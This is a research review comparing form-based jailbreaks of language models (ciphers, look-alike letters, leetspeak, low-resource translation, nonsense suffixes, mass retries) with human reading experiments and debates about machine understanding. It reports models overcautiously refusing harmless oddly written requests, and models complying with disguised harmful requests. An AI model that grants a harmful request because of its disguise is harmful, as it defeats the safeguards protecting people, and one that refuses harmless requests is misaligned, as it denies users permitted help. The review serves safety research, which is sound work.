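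The changes between languages are more informative than the size of the gaps. Even in English, the judge, GPT-4.1, recorded refusals for 32 to 72 percent of the harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found 1 to 16 percent on the same benchmark, using smaller models and a different judge. GPT-4.1 also agreed with native speakers on only 65 percent of a sample of replies in the African languages, and on 57 percent in Amharic.

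There are no comparable harm-gap figures for ciphers and other encodings on the leading models of 2026. Franco's near-zero attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 could in principle come from the models refusing anything in disguise. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 answered harmless science questions in most of Zhu and colleagues' ciphers, so it did not refuse everything disguised.

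## What fools people and what fools models

Real people also respond to how a message is written, unlike the imaginary pub-quiz helper in the earlier examples, who reads past odd letters and nonsense endings and applies the same rule every time. Psychologists have measured how readers respond to scrambled words, look-alike letters, questions with a false detail and moral problems in a foreign language. These experiments show where human reading goes wrong, but they don't measure how often a person would grant a disguised request, because none of them asked anyone to enforce a rule about what to answer.

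### Scrambled letters and digits

A message that spread online in the early 2000s said people can easily read words with jumbled letters. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tested this by tracking the eyes of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, about 40 percent of the words had letters swapped.

| Letters swapped | "Problem" becomes | Words read per minute |
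|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 |
| In the middle | probelm | 227 |
| At the end | problme | 189 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 |

The students still answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half said they hadn't understood a few words. Replacing letters slows reading much more than swapping them does. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues describe, reading took twice as long when similar-looking letters replaced some in the middle of a word ("pncblem"), and four times as long when dissimilar ones replaced some at the beginning ("fyoblem").

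Digits that resemble letters seem to hinder reading very little. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, flashed a string such as M4T3R14L for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice it, and then showed MATERIAL. Participants pressed a key to say whether the second string was a real word. They answer faster if the first string has already started to activate the word.

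| Hidden string | Experiment 1 (28 students) | Experiment 2 (24 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 651 ms | 558 ms |
| Look-alike digits (M4T3R14L) | 655 ms | 563 ms |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 668 ms | 607 ms |

The digits worked almost as well as the word, even though none of the students in either experiment already knew leetspeak. Symbols shaped like letters worked as well as the digits, but digits that look nothing like the letters they replaced did not. Perea and colleagues concluded that the shape mattered and that readers may never have registered the digits as numbers. The method measures only the first moments of recognising a single word, so reading a whole sentence in leetspeak may well be slower.

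A language model that receives text can't use the resemblance between 4 and A. It gets a token containing "4" and needs to have learned from other text that people sometimes write 4 for A. This may partly explain why the small models in Maddula's tests misunderstood more than a third of requests in leetspeak, which most people could read with a little effort.

### Look-alike letters deceive people in the opposite way

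Because people rely on shape when they read, they can confuse different strings that look alike. In *Can I Order a Burger at rnacdonalds.com?*, Marcet and Perea (2018) ran the same kind of experiment on Spanish words, replacing "m" with "rn", as in "docurnento". The fake word helped people recognise the real one nearly as much as the real word itself did. The difference was 3 milliseconds in one common typeface and 6 milliseconds in another with wider spacing.

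Fraudsters exploit this by registering web addresses that resemble those of well-known companies. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed 94 people a mix of real and misleading addresses and asked which site each one led to. They also counted an answer as correct if the person flagged a deceptive address as untrustworthy.

| Address | Correct answers |
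|---|---|
| Real | 93% |
| Misspelt, such as "twittter" | 70% |
| Look-alike letters, such as Greek rho for p in "paypal" | 53% |
| A familiar name followed by a long string that hides the true site | 26% |

Almost all participants (97 percent) had said they knew how to read a web address. The figures for individual tricks are rough because each is based on only about 85 answers (1,105 answers across 13 tricks). The instructions warned people that some addresses would be hard to read, which probably made them more careful than they would be with a real email. The team showed 40 of the participants addresses with the aids that browsers use, one of which exposes names that mix alphabets.

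Browsers don't catch every such address. Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, ran more than 9,000 test cases on seven desktop and mobile browsers and found gaps in every browser's rules. In a separate test with users, the look-alike addresses that got through were highly deceptive.

Homoglyphs therefore affect people and models for opposite reasons.

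| | A person reading a web address | A model reading a request |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | Nearly the same shapes | Different tokens |
| Whether the swapped letter matters | Yes, it leads to another website | No, the request is the same |
| Typical mistake | Overlooking the difference | Reacting to the difference |

Whether ignoring character codes helps or hurts a reader depends on the task. Overlooking a Cyrillic letter in a bank's web address is a mistake. But a clerk who overlooked the Cyrillic letters in a homoglyph jailbreak would be protected against it, because he would read the request as if it were spelled normally and refuse it as usual.

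### How readers and models recover a scrambled word

People and models can both work out what "relatinioshp" means, but they may do it differently. *Word Form Matters* (2025) examined this in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers took words of at least ten letters that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, scrambled some or all of the letters between the first and last, and compared the model's internal vectors for the two versions:

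recovery score = cosine similarity between the vector for the original word and the vector for the last token of the scrambled word

The score came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Replacing the surrounding words with underscores made hardly any difference, even for the most scrambled words.

*Word Form Matters* contrasts this with human readers, who reportedly rely more on context when a word's form is less helpful. The researchers took that claim about human readers from earlier literature and tested no people. Rayner and colleagues, whom they cite, give a reason to doubt so sharp a contrast. If readers could simply guess words from context, replaced letters would be about as easy to cope with as swapped ones, but they are far harder. The recovery score also measures only one word's vector,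 so a model could fail to rebuild that vector and still infer what the user wants from the rest of the sentence.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how much information is lost when the letters inside words are scrambled. They sorted the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, so that "form" and "from" became identical. Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct word forms became indistinguishable from another. When BERT, an older language model, had to choose between such words using the rest of an otherwise normal sentence, it was right 97 percent of the time.

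They also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on text with the inner letters of each word sorted. These models averaged 0.675 on a set of language tasks, compared with 0.712 for a model trained for the same amount of time on normal text. With four times as much training, their average rose to 0.709. So scrambled text keeps nearly all the information a reader needs, and a model can learn to use it with enough training.

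However, people see the letters in a word, while models receive tokens. Sperduti and Moreo point out that "person" and "peorsn" share all their letters, but can be unrelated tokens for a model, which then can't compare them letter by letter. The difference may be smaller for large models, since Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 often rebuilds a misspelt word from its pieces. Still, a model must have learned how those particular pieces fit together, while a person can see at once that most of the letters are in place.

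### Questions with a false detail

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original 1981 experiments, participants gave the mistaken answer to 52 percent of such questions, even though the experimenters had warned them that some questions might be wrong.

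Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested whether people were just cooperating by answering the question they thought the experimenter meant. They gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half with a false detail. Every question included "can't say" as a possible answer, and the instructions told the students to choose it for unanswerable questions. The students still gave the mistaken answer to 49 percent of the questions with a false detail and chose "can't say" for 39 percent. Some of these errors probably came from ignorance, because a separate group of students knew the relevant facts only 70 percent of the time. In two later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

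The illusion depends on meaning. Many people miss the error when a question replaces Noah with a biblical figure who resembles him, but nobody is fooled when the replacement is Nixon. The sound of a name can also matter, as when people miss the mistake in a question about what Louis Armstrong said on the moon. A common explanation is that readers compare a question with what they know and answer as soon as the match is good enough.

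Some models make the same kind of error. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna questions like these, repeating each one 1,000 times. ChatGPT overlooked more mistakes when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. For example, it was more likely to miss the mistake when a question called Snoopy a cat than when it called him a mouse. Vicuna showed no such pattern. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that later models also struggle to reject false assumptions.

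The Moses illusion relies on readers missing a change in what a question means, whereas a form-based jailbreak doesn't change what the request means. But people, like models, can fail to use knowledge they have. People who fall for the illusion often know enough to avoid it, much as the models in Bin Safi's tests could identify the meaning of a request when asked but seldom did so in an ordinary reply.

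Difficult text may affect people and models differently. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite work showing that people fall for the illusion less often when a question is harder to read, apparently because the difficulty makes them more critical. Some models refuse less often when text is strange, while others become more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B became more cautious with homoglyphs, but equally so with harmless requests.

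### Moral choices in a foreign language

Translation comes closer than any of these to a form-based jailbreak that works on people, because it can change a moral choice without changing the problem. Costa, Foucart and colleagues tested this in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) with the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. In their main experiment, 18 percent of people who read the dilemma in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44 percent of those who read it in a foreign language.

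Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. In a milder version, saving the five only requires flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one other person. About 80 percent of people accepted this in either language. If the foreign-language readers had been confused and answering at random, their figure should have moved towards 50 percent.

A foreign language might make people think harder about the number of lives, or it might dull their emotional reaction to killing someone. *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) separated these possibilities with sets of dilemmas in which saving more lives sometimes required breaking a moral rule and sometimes did not. The foreign language weakened people's adherence to the rule but did not increase their concern for the total number of lives. This loosely resembles a model that understands an encoded request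 but is less likely to refuse it.

The original study probably overstated how much language matters. Later meta-analyses, including *The Foreign Language Effect on Decision-Making* by Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), pooled many similar experiments. They also found that people accept such sacrifices more often in a foreign language, but the average effect was considerably smaller than the original jump from 18 to 44 percent.

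Even that jump is only half the size of the one Yong and colleagues found in 2023 when they gave GPT-4 harmful requests translated into Zulu. But the comparison is weak, because a dilemma has no agreed answer and the people in Costa's experiments were not breaking any instruction. Newer models may also be less affected by which language is used. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same harm gap in English as in the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested.

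### Images made to fool machines

Strings found by automated search have no obvious equivalent in text that fools people, but several studies have tested whether images designed to mislead classifiers also affect people.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw pictures for less than a tenth of a second. The pictures had been altered in ways that fooled a group of ten classifiers. Participants had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on these pictures than on ones with the same pattern of changes turned upside down, which were equally distorted. When the picture showed neither option, they were more likely to choose the label that the attack favoured. The effects were modest, and the changes were large for this kind of attack.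 Each pixel's brightness could change by up to an eighth of the full range, so a person with time to look would notice the distortion but still recognise the animal.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, asked people to guess a machine's label for an image, with no such time pressure. The images look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but a classifier labels each one with high confidence as an object such as a bagel. When people chose between the machine's label and one random alternative, they picked the machine's label about three quarters of the time, and 98 percent of them did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, they matched the machine far less often.

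People may have reasoned that a round yellowish shape is more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so the result doesn't show that they see a bagel. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) repeated this kind of test in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* and found that agreement was usually weak and depended heavily on which images and alternative labels the experimenter chose.

*Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems. Participants looked for as long as they liked at two altered photographs, neither of which showed a cat, and chose the more cat-like one. One photograph had changes that made classifiers more likely to label it "cat". People chose it slightly more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale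 of 0 to 255. Many felt their choices were arbitrary.

People are therefore sensitive to the patterns that fool image classifiers, but only very slightly. A change that makes a classifier label a picture of a vase as a cat with high confidence has only a small effect on people's answers when they are forced to choose, and they would still call the picture a vase if asked what it showed. These studies all concern vision, and their results may not apply to text.

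### Matching the conditions

A failure rate for a model and one for a person often come from very different conditions. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that a fair test should give machines the limits that people work under, or people the limits that machines work under. Compare the usual test of a model with the position of a clerk who handles requests under the same policy:

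| | A model in a jailbreak test | A clerk at work |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Sometimes thousands | A few, before the clerk stops answering |
| Memory | Each conversation starts afresh | Remembers the last odd request |
| Copies | An attacker can practise on an identical copy | No copy exists |
| Time and help | Often has to reply at once, alone | Can pause, ask what the person means or consult a colleague |

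Much of the apparent gap between models and people comes from unlimited retries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly every plain request when Hughes and colleagues sent it once, but it complied at least once with most of the requests when they sent 10,000 random variants of each. No one has tried this on a clerk, but a clerk would remember the earlier attempts and end the exchange long before the last one, an advantage that comes from memory rather than better reading.

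People can remember earlier attempts to deceive them, so fraudsters try new targets. An email to 100 employees is 100 attempts, each on someone who has not seen the others. Even if each person is unlikely to be deceived, the chance of deceiving at least one grows with the number of people, as it does with repeated attempts on a model. Unlike employees, copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest.

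Time pressure also matters. Elsayed and colleagues had to limit people to a brief glimpse to produce clear errors, which suggests that a longer look corrects some of them. Models that reason before replying get part of this benefit, and a product can add to it by letting the model ask questions or refer a case to a person. But time and motivation don't remove every human error, since people still missed the Moses error when money was at stake.

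Even under equal conditions, a person and a model would receive different inputs. A person sees the shape of a Cyrillic letter, while a model receives its character code, and more time to think wouldn't change that. Giving the model a picture of the text would make the inputs more similar. Changes to token boundaries can't affect a person, because the visible text stays the same. The image studies are only a distant parallel to appended nonsense, and nothing in them suggests that a clerk who understood a request and would otherwise refuse it would grant it because twenty meaningless fragments were added to the end.

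A fair comparison between people and models on ciphers has to start after both have decoded the message. A clerk who has written out the plain request is most comparable to a model that also writes it out before replying.

The claim that these attacks would not fool a person is therefore well founded for homoglyphs and token boundaries, and plausible for nonsense suffixes. It is less certain for translation, because using a foreign language can change people's moral choices. It doesn't apply to persuasion, which works on both people and models. For scrambled text, the reading experiments measured speed and comprehension, but not whether people judge a request differently when it is hard to read.

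No one appears to have published an experiment that gives people a refusal policy and then the same form-based jailbreak prompts as a model. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with harmless secrets, such as quiz answers. Each participant would see a request once, in plain or disguised form, with the same time limit and chance to ask questions as the model. Including permitted requests in the same disguises would show whether people were still applying the policy or had started to refuse anything odd. The experimenters could then calculate a harm gap for people and compare it directly with the model's.

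## Do these failures show that models miss the meaning?

When a model refuses a request in English and grants it in Morse code, it is tempting to conclude that it never understood the request. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Whoever understands a request recognises it in any form they can read.
2. A model trained to refuse such requests refuses the ones it recognises.
3. Models answer requests they would normally refuse once the form changes.
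4. So models do not understand those requests.

The argument depends on the word "recognise", which can mean seeing what a message asks for or seeing that a rule forbids answering it. A reader who understands a message can plausibly see what it asks for in other readable forms, but understanding it doesn't give the reader knowledge of anyone's rules. Refusing requires seeing that the rule applies. If "recognise" has the first meaning in the argument's first step and the second meaning in its second step, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if every premise is true.

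### A clerk who knows Morse code

Imagine a hotel clerk who must not tell callers which room a guest is in. The manager trained the clerk by asking for room numbers aloud in a few hundred ways and correcting the replies until every one was a polite refusal. The clerk is also fluent in Morse code. When someone asks by telegraph which room Mr Lee is in, the clerk taps back "Room 14".

The reply gives the guest's correct room number, so the clerk must have understood the message. But the clerk learned the wrong rule from the training. The practice examples fit both "never give out a room number" and "refuse when a caller asks aloud". Most adults would choose the broader rule because they can guess that it protects guests' privacy, but a clerk who had only been drilled and had never wondered why might not.

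Small changes to the story show which step towards a refusal has failed.

| What the clerk does with the message | What fails | What would suggest the same failure in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the dots and dashes into letters while thinking about dinner, and couldn't say what they asked | Understanding the request | An off-topic reply, or a translation in place of an answer |
| Reads the message and looks up the room, but never thinks of the rule | Representing the request as forbidden | A correct answer with a weak harm signal in the activations |
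| Realises that the rule forbids an answer, but replies out of habit | Acting on the judgement | A correct answer with a strong harm signal |

Only the clerk who copies the request without paying attention to it has failed to understand, and that clerk couldn't have supplied the room number. GPT-4 sometimes behaved like that clerk in 2023, when it translated a request in Hmong instead of answering it. A jailbreak that produces a specific and correct answer is therefore evidence that the model worked out what was being asked. A vague answer is weaker evidence, because a model could produce one from a few familiar words.

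A model that replies at once has no decoded copy of the message to reconsider, so "reads the message but never thinks of the rule" may describe how it usually works better than it describes any real clerk.

### Does understanding carry over to other forms?

Models do connect instances of the same thing presented in very different ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews research on features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for particular things or properties. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages, and to photographs. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its own physical form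 was, it replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore also influences what the model writes.

Another team found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of computer code that draw eyes on a screen. Beckmann and Queloz call this ability to connect many appearances of a thing to one representation "conceptual understanding". It is close to what the first premise requires. But representing one object is much simpler than representing a whole request, and the ability can't help until the model can read the form a request is written in. In He and colleagues' cipher experiment, the harm signal was near chance until the model had learned the ciphers.

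Even for forms that a model can read, the premise is too strong, because the model may not use that ability. Bin Safi's small models often failed to decode requests that they were able to decode, much as people who fall for the Moses illusion fail to use what they know. A safer premise is that whoever understands a request can, in suitable conditions, recognise it in other forms they can read. Under this premise, a single failure doesn't show a lack of understanding.

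A more serious challenge comes from errors that no person would make. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. They call such understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

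Their argument concerns what a test can prove. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept. It assigns 1 to each example that the person would accept and 0 to each that the person would reject. The correct interpretation is *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short set of questions can be enough to catch them. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The team calls such a set of questions S a keystone:

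for people: if *f* = *f\** on every question in S, then *f* = *f\** everywhere

If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, they may pass a test that would show understanding in a person and still have the wrong interpretation. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 28 percent of examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the error rate expected from guessing.

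This framework fits refusal well. Let *f* be 1 for requests that the reader refuses and 0 for the rest, and let S be a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests in plain English. A model can match *f\** on all of S and then differ from it when the same requests are written in a cipher, so good results on plain requests don't show that the model applies the same policy to other forms. But the drilled clerk could also pass every spoken test and fail on the telegraph message, so such a benchmark may not be a keystone for people either.

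*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the potemkin study. It objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding, and that the study had no human comparison group. The post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. It also points out that reasoning models were more consistent. When asked whether their own examples were valid, GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent. But o3-mini still made many errors on related questions. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025.

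Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reject the metaphor of an empty façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot its own mistake, so something relevant lay behind its answers. We cannot tell from its behaviour whether the mechanism for applying the scheme was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden. The same uncertainty arises when a model has the information it needs to refuse a request but answers it anyway.

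### Does recognising a request lead to refusing it?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone illustrates the difference with babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In experiments that don't require them to hold anything, they look longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

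Not every failure can be explained this way. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. The vocal tract was no longer an obstacle, so his failure was much better evidence that he lacked the ability. Firestone advises removing such obstacles before concluding that a competence is missing.

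For a disguised request, that means having the model write out the plain version before it replies. When Bin Safi did this with small models, they usually refused more often, so they could already refuse the request to some extent, but the disguise had kept them from doing so. If a model decodes the request accurately and still doesn't refuse, the fault must be in how it judges the request or how it acts on that judgement.

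Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. One of their cases closely resembles the dispute over ciphers. One study found that models matched people on letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Other researchers then shuffled the order of the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original team replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without tools. A cipher likewise adds work to the task of judging a request, so we can't tell from the result alone which part went wrong.

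The way researchers ask a question can hide a model's ability too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study that compared "every child has studied" with "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when researchers measured which sentence the models gave a higher probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and tokenisation among the things that can affect performance in this way. Kaplan and colleagues found that models often rebuild words from unusual tokens, which fits this view because odd token boundaries change the input without destroying its meaning.

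Queloz and Beckmann explain why a model may fail to use an ability it has. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day, with each panel leaving notes for the next. Many mechanisms, some careful and some crude, contribute to each word of a reply, and none of them alone controls the result. Queloz and Beckmann describe four ways a sound mechanism can fail to determine the result.

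| What goes wrong | Example outside jailbreaks | Possible counterpart in jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism stays inactive | Llama 3's arithmetic rules of thumb each work only for certain ranges of numbers | An appended nonsense string |
| It is active but misapplied | A model with an accurate street map loses track of its position | A request in program code that the model hasn't fully put together |
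| Other mechanisms outweigh it | A model judges a valid argument to be invalid because its premises are implausible | An agreeable opening to the reply |
| The model has too little computation | A model solves a maths problem only if it can write out its reasoning | A hard cipher that the model must answer at once |

Queloz and Beckmann themselves make only the link to appended strings. The other links fit what researchers have measured in open models, but a single jailbreak could involve more than one of these failures.

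The street-map case shows that a model's behaviour can be misleading about what it has learned. Researchers trained a small model to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. It nearly always produced legal turns, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, and it did badly when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that it had not recovered the city's true map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found a faithful map in its activations. On unfamiliar routes, the model recorded its position on that map too weakly, and a wrong intersection could displace the correct one.

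Queloz and Beckmann count a model as understanding what it is doing when its output comes from mechanisms that suit the task, are correctly applied and are in control. By this standard, a jailbroken model may understand the task of answering the question, since its answer is accurate and draws on the right knowledge, but it fails at the task of deciding whether to answer. They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold, which is how reliably that understanding governs what the model does. Hold fails when a jailbreak prevents refusal but leaves the harm signal strong.

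The second premise is false for many jailbreaks, because a model can still have a measurable harm signal when persuasion, role-play or an agreeable opening gets it to answer. The competence defence supports the claim that the model understands the request, but it gives little reassurance about safety, because the ability to refuse doesn't help a user who receives a dangerous answer.

### Could refusals rest on a shortcut?

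A model might also have refused the plain request for the wrong reason. In machine learning, a shortcut is a pattern that a system relies on because it happens to give the right answers in training or on a test, even though it isn't what the task was meant to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues, discusses this problem.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a model reads an argument, such as that people who stole a car at 17 should not permanently lose the right to vote, and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. The options are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did almost as well as people on such questions, but words such as "not" helped predict the correct choice. When researchers altered the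 questions to remove these clues, BERT did about as well as it would have by guessing.

A learner that takes a shortcut may still be able to learn the proper method. Firestone describes image classifiers that labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant because they relied on texture. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained such classifiers on images in which texture no longer indicated the right label, the classifiers began to rely on shape. Their original errors came from using what had worked on their training images.

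Safety training can reward shortcuts in the same way. If most of the harmful examples are in plain English and contain alarming words, a model can learn to refuse partly because of those words. Some models refuse harmless requests because they sound alarming, and Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless and harmful text equally often when it contained look-alike letters. So neither a refusal nor an answer proves whether a model understood the request.

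But a model can use a shortcut to decide when to refuse and still fully understand the request. The clerk may have learned to refuse on hearing the words "room number", and still understand the telegraph message perfectly. BERT's shortcut was stronger evidence against understanding because it explained the model's correct answers. To make the same case against a jailbroken model, a sceptic would have to show that a shortcut could produce its accurate and detailed answer to the encoded request.

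### How often does a change of form still work?

The third premise was true of the leading models of 2023 but now needs qualification. Fixed disguises almost never work on Anthropic's 2026 models, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that attacks that adjusted the prompt after each failure still worked. It also found that newer versions were not always more resistant than older ones. Such attacks can change the content of a request or the reasons given for it, so their success is weaker evidence about how models handle changes of form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists predictable behaviour outside the training data as an unsolved problem.

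Random variation is a further problem for the argument. When Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet variants that had worked once before, they failed more often than not. The prompt was the same each time, and so was the model's processing of it up to the first word of the reply. If every harmful answer showed a lack of understanding, the model would have to understand the prompt on some attempts and not on others, even though the only difference was which words the software happened to pick. It is far more natural to say that the model understood the prompt to the same degree each time, and that its tendency to refuse was too weak to make it refuse every time.

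Some reported successes don't belong in this argument because the model never granted the request. Bin Safi warned that a study that counts every reply except a refusal as a success also counts off-topic replies. Those replies are evidence that the model missed the meaning.

### Could models lack understanding for another reason?

Even if jailbreaks don't show that models lack understanding, they may lack it anyway. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean any observable piece of language, including ordinary text, so their use of the word is much wider than a change of spelling or encoding. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them:

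M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Understanding an expression *e* means recovering the intent *i* behind it. That intent concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened.

Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. Two English speakers, one on each island, use the cable to send each other messages, and the octopus learns to predict the replies from patterns in the text. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk, but it has never seen a rope or a coconut. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can only produce a vague compliment. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller argue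 that more text wouldn't help, because text doesn't contain the link between words and things.

On Bender and Koller's account, a Base64 string and its English original are two expressions with the same intent. A system can convert one form into the other without grasping that intent. Jailbreaks therefore matter very little on this account, because a text-only model would lack meaning whether it refused every harmful request in every cipher or none of them. Anyone who cites jailbreaks in support of Bender and Koller needs a further argument.

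They also limit their claim to systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from examples labelled with how two passages are related, or from computer code that comes with tests of its results. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and post-training rewards them for answers that work. The argument therefore doesn't apply to these models in its original form, although one can still ask how much meaning they learn from these additions.

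Beckmann and Queloz challenge the argument more directly by pointing to what a text-only model learned. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to suggest legal moves in new games. Probes could read the contents of the board's squares from its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. The model had therefore learned to represent the hidden state behind the sequences of moves. A sceptic can reply that the moves in a board game completely determine the position, while the words in a conversation only hint at what the speaker wants. Much of the disagreement is about how closely everyday text resembles a list of Othello moves in this respect.

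Mitchell and Krakauer are more cautious, citing a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They describe human understanding as based on concepts and compact models of cause and effect, while language models use statistical patterns at a scale no person could match. They suggest that if these patterns support the same abilities, the patterns may count as a new kind of understanding, and calling them "shortcuts" may no longer make sense.

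Form-based jailbreaks fit the view that people and models understand differently. A capable model can read Base64 fluently, which hardly any person can, but some models have stopped refusing harmful requests because of details that a person would ignore. This difference doesn't necessarily make a model's understanding worse. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's method merely because people don't use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's mistakes as slips but treat a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks the underlying ability.

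### The conclusion that survives

Jailbreaks that change only the form of a request support the narrower conclusion that a model can understand a disguised request and still treat it differently from the plain version. Its refusals of plain requests are therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same requests in other forms. This holds for the models and disguises where researchers have seen this difference, and it leaves open whether any model understands language in Bender and Koller's sense.

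The broader positions make different predictions, so different results would count against them.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A jailbroken model doesn't understand the request | Specific, correct answers to encoded requests, which several studies have found |
| The failure is one of performance, and the model is able to refuse | The model writes out the plain request accurately, has time to consider it, and still answers |
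| Refusals rest on shortcuts | The harm gap stays the same in new forms that share no surface clues with the safety training |
| Success on human tests proves little about models | Models that pass those tests make no more odd errors afterwards than people who pass them |
| Text alone cannot teach meaning | A model trained only on text reliably solves new practical problems that depend on how words relate to things |
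| People and models understand in different ways | Under matched conditions, both make the same errors and rely on similar internal processes |
| A model's understanding is spread over many mechanisms | Disabling one mechanism removes the abilities to explain, apply and judge a concept all at once |

The tests of performance and shortcuts are easy to run, because they need only matched requests and a record of what the model decoded. Testing whether text alone can teach meaning is harder, because researchers would need a capable model that had never learned from images, human ratings or checked answers, and would have to agree beforehand on which practical problems were new to it.

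## Designing refusals that follow meaning

A model that refuses a request in English should also refuse it in Base64, Arabizi or random capitals, as long as it can read them, and it should keep answering harmless questions in those forms. Let R(x) be the probability that the model refuses a request x, and let f(x) be the same request in another form. The aim is:

R(f(x)) = R(x) for every form f that the model can read

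Making refusals follow meaning requires more than keeping the harm gap, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, unchanged. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 15 percent of harmless ones in plain text, but 85 and 5 percent in a cipher. The gap is 80 percentage points in both forms, yet the model lets through three times as many harmful requests in the cipher. The aim applies only if the rewrite leaves the request itself unchanged, which a past-tense version may not.

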